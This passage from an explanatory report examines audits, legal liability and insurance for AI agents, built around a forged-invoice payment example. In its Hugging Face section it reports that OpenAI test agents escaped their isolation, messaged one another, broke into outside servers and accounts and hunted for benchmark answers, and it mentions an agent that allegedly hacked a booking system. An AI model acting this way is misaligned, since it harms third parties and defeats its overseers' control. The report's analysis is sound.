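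- **Access:** The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, without redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises or forbid copying.
- **Independence:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- **Conclusion:** The auditor states whether the developer substantially complied and describes any material deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

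The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Exceeding that sum would take more than 12,500 payments of $80,000. The Act also does not require audits of vendors or deployers as such, so it would not have led anyone to examine the manufacturer's invoice agent.

An auditor under the Illinois Act checks whether a developer follows a framework that the developer wrote. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, but the Act does not specify the thresholds. A developer with lenient thresholds could therefore receive a clean report.

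A bill in Congress would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers introduce law to establish oversight of advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before a House committee. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of examination:

- An annual compliance audit, similar to the one in Illinois, would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
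- A continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organisation" would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether it follows them.

At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the final text before officials saw it. The bill uses the same thresholds for catastrophe as Illinois, so it would not cover the invoice agent either.

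### Levels of assurance

An auditor who has tried to defeat a safeguard can be more certain of their conclusion than one who has only read the developer's description of it, even if both reach the same conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference visible. The paper's lead author works at AVERI, an institute for AI auditing.

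At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly examines particular systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of advanced AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines more of the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

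AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but would need ways to verify evidence without trusting whoever supplies it.

The same idea would help in an audit of the invoice agent. An auditor who reads the manufacturer's approval policy learns what should happen. A second who inspects the payment system finds the exemption for matching invoices, and a third who sends a forged e-mail to a copy of the system sees how the agent responds. If all three wrote "controls in place", a reader could not tell how much each had checked.

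The Illinois Act does not set a level of assurance for audits. Auditors must describe their methods and the information they reviewed, so an expert reader could estimate the level unless the developer redacts too much.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders need audits to know whether safeguards work, because public documents alone are not enough. Some details are rightly confidential, and others take expertise to interpret. Companies that check their own work also have a reason to judge it too favorably. These points support auditing in general, but the case for requiring audits by law also depends on the premise that companies with weak safeguards are unlikely to volunteer for them.

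Vendors choose and pay their AIUC-1 auditors, and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and received inflated ratings. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Its founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if a certified agent failed, but this incentive applies only to losses that AIUC insures.

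The Illinois General Assembly banned fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still fear that a harsh report will lose it next year's contract. The FRONTIER Act would counter that fear by putting a verifier's licence at risk if it approved inadequate safeguards. If a harsh report would cost a verifier a $1 million contract and losing its licence would cost it $10 million, leniency would be more profitable unless the chance of losing the licence exceeded 10%. The threat therefore works only if someone regularly checks the verifiers' work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body to do this, modelled on the one that oversees US financial auditors. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients.

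A verifier could also protect its licence by listing every conceivable weakness, since the bill would not penalise a verifier that had reported a problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Regulators would then have to work out which warnings mattered.

**Audit conclusions go out of date quickly.** If a vendor updates its agent every month, an annual audit describes the current version for one month in twelve. Quarterly tests would raise that to four months. Brundage and colleagues accept that parts of a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when a condition changes. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change fast, and major releases or incidents would trigger new reviews.

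AIUC suggests re-examining only what a change affects. A new model would require new tests of how the agent handles forgeries, but the finding that one agent can both change an account and pay into it would still hold, because that depends on permissions. The objection is therefore strong against audits that only measure a model's behaviour and much weaker against audits of access and management.

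**Auditors lack agreed criteria.** Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the Illinois Act describes a profession that does not yet exist. Financial auditors have detailed rules on what counts as a material error, but there are no comparable rules for catastrophic risk from AI. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same developer and disagree.

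One reply is that auditors can start with questions that don't require such rules. They can check whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether it followed its own framework and whether a safeguard was switched on. Illinois takes roughly this approach, though it lets developers set much of the standard.

The FRONTIER Act would require each prospective verifier to submit its own benchmarks and methods for approval. Several approaches could compete, and the government could revoke a licence if new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete. But verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to estimate either.

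The lack of criteria matters much less for the invoice agent, because accountants already have a rule on dividing duties and an auditor can check compliance by reading a list of permissions.

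## Who is liable under existing law when an agent causes harm

If nobody examines the invoice agent's permissions before the $80,000 is sent, someone has to bear the loss. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, so claimants must rely on older rules, which vary somewhat between states. The table applies five of these rules to the payment example, drawing partly on an overview by the law firm Dickinson Wright, *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

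| Route | What the claimant must prove | Whom it reaches | The $80,000 payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency law | The defendant was using the program when it acted | Deployer or individual user | The payment counts as the manufacturer's own act |
| Contract | An agreement and a breach of it | Whoever the agreement binds | The supplier can usually still demand its money |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a careless act or omission, and harm that resulted | Anyone who was careless | Carelessness is easy to show, but many courts do not compensate purely financial losses |
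| Product liability | A defect in a product that injured someone or damaged property | Developer, vendor and other sellers | Probably no claim, for the same reason |
| Computer-crime law | Knowing or intentional access without permission | Whoever meant to gain access | No claim against the manufacturer, whose agent used only systems it was allowed to use |

### The agent as its user's instrument

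In law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, called the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so an AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense.

A company has fewer excuses for harm caused by an AI agent than for harm caused by an employee. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm an employee causes after abandoning the job for their own purposes, such as taking the delivery van to a casino. Lawyers call this a "frolic", and Dickinson Wright points out that a company cannot claim its software was on one.

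But agency law only determines whose act it was. The claimant also needs a rule that makes the act wrongful. A car is likewise its driver's instrument, but a driver who hits someone isn't always liable.

The supplier in the payment example has a claim for payment because it delivered goods under a contract. Paying a stranger does not normally discharge a debt, so the manufacturer would probably have to pay again. The main exception is when the supplier's own carelessness helped the fraudster. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's e-mail account to send false payment instructions to another dealer, which was buying cars from it. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial to decide whether one dealer should bear the loss for failing to take ordinary care, or whether both should share it in proportion to their fault. The case did not involve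 AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent that acted on the e-mail.

Agents can also make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can bind its user even if no human reviewed the deal. If the manufacturer's agent misread a stock report and ordered 10,000 valves instead of 1,000, the manufacturer would probably have to honour the order. It would owe the fraudster nothing, since nobody can enforce an agreement obtained by fraud, but this rule helps little if the manufacturer has already paid.

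*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a company that denied responsibility for its software. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own answers. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its policy and awarded about C$650 in damages. This was a final decision on the merits, but a small-claims tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts.

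Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with the tribunal. That seems likely when an agent makes false statements to customers. The invoice agent made a different kind of mistake by treating someone else's false statement as true.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software vendor can be liable under agency law for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. The "agent" here is the company Workday, not its program. In 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim. The judge did not find in either ruling that Workday had discriminated against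 anyone.

The theory may not extend far beyond employment, because it relies on American anti-discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include an employer's agents. No similar definition would make the vendor of an AI agent that handles invoices responsible for its customer's debts.

In *Governing AI Agents*, law professor Noam Kolt uses agency law mainly as a guide to what can go wrong. He notes that principals have always had trouble with agents who know more than they do, have wide discretion and may not be loyal. Principals traditionally respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work as well on AI systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can easily interpret.

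### What counts as careless

Under negligence law, people are expected to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution would cost less than the loss it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose the manufacturer can expect 0.5 misdirected payments a year, or one every two years. A control costing $20,000 a year would cut that to 0.1. Each payment is worth $80,000, so the control saves:

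*(0.5 − 0.1) × $80,000 = $32,000 a year*

Leaving the control out looks careless because $32,000 is more than $20,000, but that depends on what precautions the manufacturer already takes. If telephone checks had already reduced the expected number to 0.2, the same control would save only $8,000 a year, and a reasonable company could decide against it.

The calculation must use the risk as it looked before the loss, and it should include foreseeable losses to other people. If each misdirected payment also cost subcontractors $20,000, the control would save $40,000 a year, though the manufacturer would gain only $32,000.

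Few juries decide negligence by calculation. They usually hear evidence about what similar companies do, which is hard to establish for agents because practices are still forming. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, makes this point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. A 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, by Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues, similarly concludes that developers who skip the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to liability, although how courts will apply negligence law is uncertain.

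The claimant must also show that the omission caused this loss, usually to the standard of "more likely than not". The $20,000 control prevents four out of five misdirected payments, so it would probably have stopped this one.

Suppose a weaker control, a $5,000 filter, would stop 40% of misdirected payments and save $16,000 a year. Leaving it out would be careless, but a claimant could not show that it would probably have stopped any given payment. If the chance were 40% for every claimant, the company might never have to pay for leaving the filter out.

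The larger obstacle to recovering the $80,000 is that many American courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, without injury or damage to property. If the companies have a contract, courts typically leave them to settle the matter under its terms. The subcontractor has no contract with the manufacturer and lost only money, so it would probably recover nothing even if the manufacturer had been careless. Carelessness would matter more in a dispute like *Beau Townsend*. If a court held the manufacturer 70% responsible and the supplier 30%, the manufacturer would owe the supplier $56,000 and the supplier would bear the other $24,000.

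### Defective products

Product liability is the most direct way for an injured person to sue developers and vendors, because it does not require a contract with them. Under strict product liability, the maker must pay for harm caused by a defect, no matter how careful the maker was.

Strict liability differs from negligence in who bears the losses from accidents that happen even though everyone has taken reasonable precautions. With the $20,000 control in place, the manufacturer still expects 0.1 misdirected payments a year, an average loss of $8,000 a year. Under negligence law, whoever suffers that loss bears it. Strict liability would shift it to someone else, if it covered financial losses at all.

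Calo thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts see AI as socially useful. Even in product cases, many courts call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which comes close to Hand's comparison. One such alternative for the invoice agent would be a default setting that holds payments to recently changed accounts.

Another dispute is whether software is a "product". *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on AI. Megan Garcia sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the theory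 was not tested at trial.

The distinction between design and ideas should help people harmed by an agent, because deleting a file or sending a payment does not express an idea. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, has argued that product liability is well suited to AI when combined with regulation, as it is for medical products. The proposed AI LEAD Act would write product liability for AI into federal law.

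The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules. An update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release, which can matter for agents because they change so often.

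Claimants must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive helps them in several ways:

- A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible.
- If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A court can also presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.
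- The maker remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply security updates.

None of this would help recover the $80,000, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used purely for work are excluded. A family whose agent deleted its photographs could have a claim, but the manufacturer, the supplier and a subcontractor trading as a company could not.

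The directive also depends on national legislation, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. A private claimant cannot rely on a directive directly against a company, so claimants in a country that misses the deadline will have to wait until its parliament passes the legislation.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more claimants by making claims based on fault easier to prove. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a defendant's breach of duty caused an AI system's output, and they could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses that lose money because of an agent's mistake must therefore rely on contracts and on each country's law of fault.

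### Computer crime without a criminal intent

Hacking laws were written for people who meant to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000. California's equivalent requires the defendant to have acted knowingly, which Dickinson Wright says is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill in the US Senate, responds to that difficulty.

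The problem can affect consumers. According to Axios, a man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

The user wanted a place, which he could have got legitimately through a cancellation. If he didn't know how the agent would obtain it, he lacked the intent that American hacking laws require, though Australian law would govern the actual dispute. The vendor presumably didn't know about the request. A negligence claim would avoid the question of intent, because the claimant could argue that the vendor should have prevented the agent from attacking a website.

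But the person who missed the class may have lost only the price of it, and their simplest remedy is to ask the gym for a refund. The booking company has more reason to sue, because it may have had to repair its system. Many harms of this kind could go uncompensated even if the law were clear.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

A California law known as AB 316 has applied since 1 January 2026 to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that these defendants cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

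If the supplier sued in California, none of the manufacturer, the vendor or the developer could argue in its defense that the agent had changed the account number by itself. The same restriction would apply to the user in the fitness case if it had happened there.

However, AB 316 does not itself make any of them liable. A claimant still has to prove every element of an existing claim, including knowledge if the claim requires it. The law also expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and other people's fault. For example, the manufacturer could still blame the fraudster, and the vendor could show that the manufacturer had switched off a safeguard.

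AB 316 forbids a developer from arguing that its agent acted on its own, but the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. They may be hard to tell apart. A developer can use the foreseeability argument to raise its agent's unpredictability again, although it then has to bring evidence. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges distinguish the two arguments.

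### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it had tried to isolate the models from the internet. The agents got around the isolation and looked for the answers. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that the agents inferred Hugging Face might have the answers.

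The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or software packages, according to MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach*. Outside Hugging Face, the agents took control of an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal, and used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services.

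The main dates come from OpenAI's accounts:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had caused an outage. The leaders handling it did not grasp the significance of the messages. Testing later resumed.
- **11 July:** Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers.
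- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19–21 July:** OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and its staff traced the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its own role.
- **26 August:** OpenAI published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation.

Hugging Face had the clearest claim. It indicated that it would take no legal action, and the chipmaker Nvidia then agreed to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI instead on 29 September. It wants a court order to stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission and from using unfair business practices.

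LASST has two problems that Hugging Face would not have had. First, LASST says that, as far as it knows, nobody has hacked it. It therefore relies on California's unfair competition law and argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Second, LASST also relies on AB 316, which refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI may dispute whether AB 316 applies.

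The other problem is proving that OpenAI knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own, but does not prove this knowledge. LASST tries to address this by alleging that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The company's failure to act on what its staff saw in May could support that allegation. But seeing agents reach the internet is different from knowing that they would attack a particular company, and carelessness alone is not wilful blindness. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

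California's attorney general, who sued on 16 November, has an easier route. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. On this theory, the state needn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack or knew of it at the time. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and says the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

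In its complaint, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its published accounts OpenAI credits its own monitoring. In both versions, OpenAI connected the agents to the intrusion about nine days after they first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with court orders and the surrender of profits, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting violations another way, such as by the number of people misled, could make the total far higher. An order to change how it tests models would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than a $400,000 penalty.

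OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That argument would not be a complete defence to negligence, because a whole industry can be careless, but it could influence a judge's view of what was reasonable.

Fifteen other states have demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and Alabama has issued a subpoena. Florida has filed a broader lawsuit, which names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally and seeks a court order barring the company from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. As of mid-November, no court had decided whether OpenAI broke California law.

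### Whether agents create a responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about cases like this since before language models. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article on machines that learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can adequately foresee or control what a learning machine will do.
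3. The machine itself cannot bear responsibility.
4. So for some harms, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

Syed and colleagues include harm with "no identifiable liable party" in their catalogue of agent failures, but they give no legal argument for including it.

The third premise is true of liability today, since an AI agent has no money and nobody can sue it. The second premise is much too strong if it concerns kinds of harm. OpenAI could not have predicted which flaws its agents would exploit, but it was testing their ability to hack, with safeguards reduced, and its staff had already seen them reach the internet. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wording of the forged e-mail, but it could have foreseen this familiar kind of fraud.

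The first premise is plausible for blame and punishment, but weaker for a duty to pay. Strict liability makes companies compensate people for harm even when the companies took reasonable care to avoid it. One can defend this as fair because the company, unlike the victim, chose the activity and profits from it. Someone who rejects that defence objects to strict liability in general, for exploding bottles and dangerous chemicals as well as AI.

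In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, laws that depend on intention could let the programs' users escape liability. They propose applying objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, to the people and organisations behind the programs. Courts already use such standards widely.

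The gap argument is therefore strongest for hacking laws and others that require intent. If nobody planned or knew about the agents' break-in, there may be no one to convict, even though a human who did the same would be a criminal. Negligence law also leaves some harm uncompensated when everyone has been careful, as in the remaining $8,000 a year, but the same happens when a well-maintained car suffers a freak brake failure. Legislators can change who bears those losses without settling who was to blame.

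For most other harms, someone is liable in principle, but victims go unpaid for practical reasons. The biggest obstacle may be proving who did what. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem: responsibility is spread among a developer, a vendor and a deployer, and rules that rely on them to inform one another do not solve it. Several of these parties may be at fault at once, but a claimant who cannot see their records may be unable to tell this from a case where nobody is at fault.

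Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside an AI system to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, the event itself may be enough evidence. That inference is weaker for the invoice agent, because a payment to a forged account can result from a faulty model, a wrong setting or a convincing forgery.

Even a claimant who wins may not be paid in full. Suppose a small vendor with $2 million in assets releases a faulty update that diverts 100 payments of $80,000 each. Even if the vendor is liable for the entire $8 million, its customers would recover at most a quarter of their losses. The vendor would also have had too little reason to prevent the fault, since it could not lose more than it owned.

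Some victims never make a claim. The fitness customer lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and Hugging Face chose not to sue. A public authority can take action, as California did, but penalties paid to a state do not compensate the companies whose accounts the agents entered.

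## How contracts, insurance and proposed statutes shift the cost

The party liable for a loss may not be the one that bears it. If a court orders a company to pay $80,000 and an insurer or vendor reimburses the company, the insurer or vendor bears the loss. A loss can also stay with someone who was never liable, such as a subcontractor whose business suffers while it waits to be paid.

Companies use contracts and insurance to settle in advance who will bear many losses. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a loss or a legal claim. Insurance moves a loss to an insurer in return for a premium, unless the policy has a clause, called an exclusion, that removes that loss from the cover.

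### Following the $80,000

Suppose the manufacturer pays its supplier again, as it probably must, and then tries to recover the money. It pays the vendor $12,000 a year for the invoice agent. Its insurance policy covers misdirected payments, with a $10,000 deductible (the part of each loss that the manufacturer bears itself).

| What the manufacturer does | Term that decides the result | Recovered | Loss still with the manufacturer |
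| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pays the supplier again | The contract for the goods | $0 | $80,000 |
| Claims against the vendor for a faulty agent | A cap equal to the past year's fees | $12,000 at most | $68,000 |
| Invokes the vendor's indemnity | A promise limited to copyright claims | $0 | $68,000 |
| Claims on its insurance, with no AI exclusion | The deductible | $58,000 | $10,000 |
| Claims on its insurance, with an AI exclusion | The exclusion | $0 | $68,000 |

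The cap applies even if the vendor was entirely at fault, although courts in many states will not enforce a cap in cases of fraud or gross negligence. The manufacturer cannot recover even the $12,000 unless it shows that the vendor broke the contract.

A broader indemnity against any claim resulting from the agent's errors might have covered the supplier's demand. A contract can also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Under such a clause, the manufacturer might have to pay the vendor's legal costs if the subcontractor sued the vendor.

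Liability caps keep some vendors in business. Without caps, a vendor with $2 million in assets could owe $8 million and go bankrupt if its faulty update diverted 100 payments of $80,000 each. If its contracts capped liability at $12,000 for each of 100 customers, the vendor would owe $1.2 million and survive. But its customers would bear the other $6.8 million, and the vendor would have less reason to test its next update.

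### Developers' terms

One of the largest AI developers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake, according to Dickinson Wright, which does not name the company. Between the developer and its customer, such a clause leaves the whole loss with the customer, but it does not bind outsiders who never agreed to the terms. The owner of a server that an agent damaged, for example, can still sue the developer.

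Other developers' terms are similar, but small differences in wording matter for agents:

- Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" as steps its services take on a user's behalf, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. This clearly includes what an agent does.
- An older OpenAI agreement for US government buyers makes the customer responsible for all activities in its account, whoever or whatever carries them out.
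- xAI's enterprise terms make the customer responsible for actions that the customer or its "Permitted Users" take in its accounts. A customer could argue that an agent's unrequested action was neither, though a court might reply that the agent was only the customer's instrument.

Since 30 September 2026, OpenAI's terms have required people who use its Dots agents to set appropriate limits, monitor the agents and accept liability for their transactions, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a tracker of changes to companies' terms. A business can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the past twelve months, a cap like the one in the table above, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

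Developers do offer some protection in return. OpenAI's *Service Terms* indemnify enterprise customers against certain claims over output, chiefly claims that it infringes intellectual property. That helps a company if its agent copies a photograph into an advertisement, but not if the agent pays a fraudster. Developers can also exclude connections to other software from their promises. In its business terms for US government buyers, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for features that other companies supply through its services.

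Economists would usually place a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, argues that this is often the developer, which controls the system's design, training and safeguards. In the payment example, it was probably the customer, a manufacturer that could have stopped one agent from both changing an account number and paying into it. A clause that makes the customer solely responsible suits that case, but the customer would also bear the loss if a faulty model update had caused it.

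### General-liability exclusions

A manufacturer left with $68,000 in costs might hope its general liability policy will help. Such a policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Many US insurers base these policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

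| Form | Harm it excludes | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | An agent turns off a building's heating, and a burst pipe floods the shop next door |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An agent publishes a false accusation about a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under separate cover for products and completed work | An agent sends a wrong setting to a heater the company sold, which starts a fire |

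The Insurance Services Office's exclusion forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses" (CG 40 48, *Exclusion*, 2025). An agent that runs on a language model fits this definition even when the harm comes from a command it sends to a heater.

The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that this phrase can exclude losses with only an incidental connection to AI. If an agent ordered a delivery and a visitor tripped over the boxes, an insurer might try to refuse the claim. An exclusion limited to claims "for" harm by AI would give the insurer a weaker argument.

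None of this changes who bears the $80,000. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording of all three forms, and none mentions purely financial loss. General liability insurance would not normally cover a company's own misdirected payment anyway, so the exclusion in the worked example would have to be in another policy, such as one for crime or cyber losses.

The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion that is more relevant to financial harm. It excludes claims over any use or development of AI from several types of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays when a company's professional mistakes cost a client money. A vendor with this exclusion might have no cover for the manufacturer's claim against it.

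By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show that it has put one in any policy. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusion forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). He defended exclusions by saying that insurers might otherwise refuse a customer altogether.

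Most insurance policies still neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risks fall into this "silent" category, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will advise clients to go elsewhere. Verisk is nevertheless considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

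### Cyber insurance and policies for agents

Cyber insurance usually pays only if there has been a security event, such as a break-in. Agents can cause losses without one, because they often use access that their deployer gave them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes a company that lets an agent into its network to repair weaknesses. The agent instead exploits a weakness and exposes private data, with no hacker involved. The fraudster in the payment example didn't break in either, so the manufacturer would need cover for deception. Crime policies often cover payments by deceived employees, but the insurer could dispute whether software counts as an employee.

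The victim of an agent's attack may have better insurance cover than the company that ran the agent. The law firm Stewarts explains in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that a typical cyber policy pays for unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, so a company in Hugging Face's position could probably claim. The company that ran the agent cannot assume that its own cyber policy covers an attack on someone else. Its errors-and-omissions policy will generally require a wrongful act by the company itself, which is hard to establish if nobody knows why the agent attacked.

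A few insurers now sell policies that expressly cover AI. The table draws on Armilla AI (2026), a seller's own announcement; National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* for Cowbell; Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* for Testudo; and Hindustan Times for Munich Re.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Limits and conditions |
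| --- | --- | --- |
| Armilla | Claims over an agent's wrong decisions or misuse of tools, among other harms | Up to $25 million per organisation; includes an independent certification of the system |
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
| Cowbell | A business's own losses and other people's claims, potentially including misdirected transactions | For small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents; available from 1 January 2027 |
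| Testudo | Other people's losses from AI errors, including purely financial ones | For companies that use AI, but not for developers or vendors |

The manufacturer lost its own money, so a policy that pays only other people's claims would not reimburse it for the diverted payment. Cowbell's policy may cover misdirected transactions, but it applies when an AI system exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data, or produces inaccurate or unsafe output. The invoice agent had authority to pay and needed no approval, so the manufacturer would have to argue that the altered account number was inaccurate output. The insurer could reply that the agent had copied the number exactly from the e-mail.

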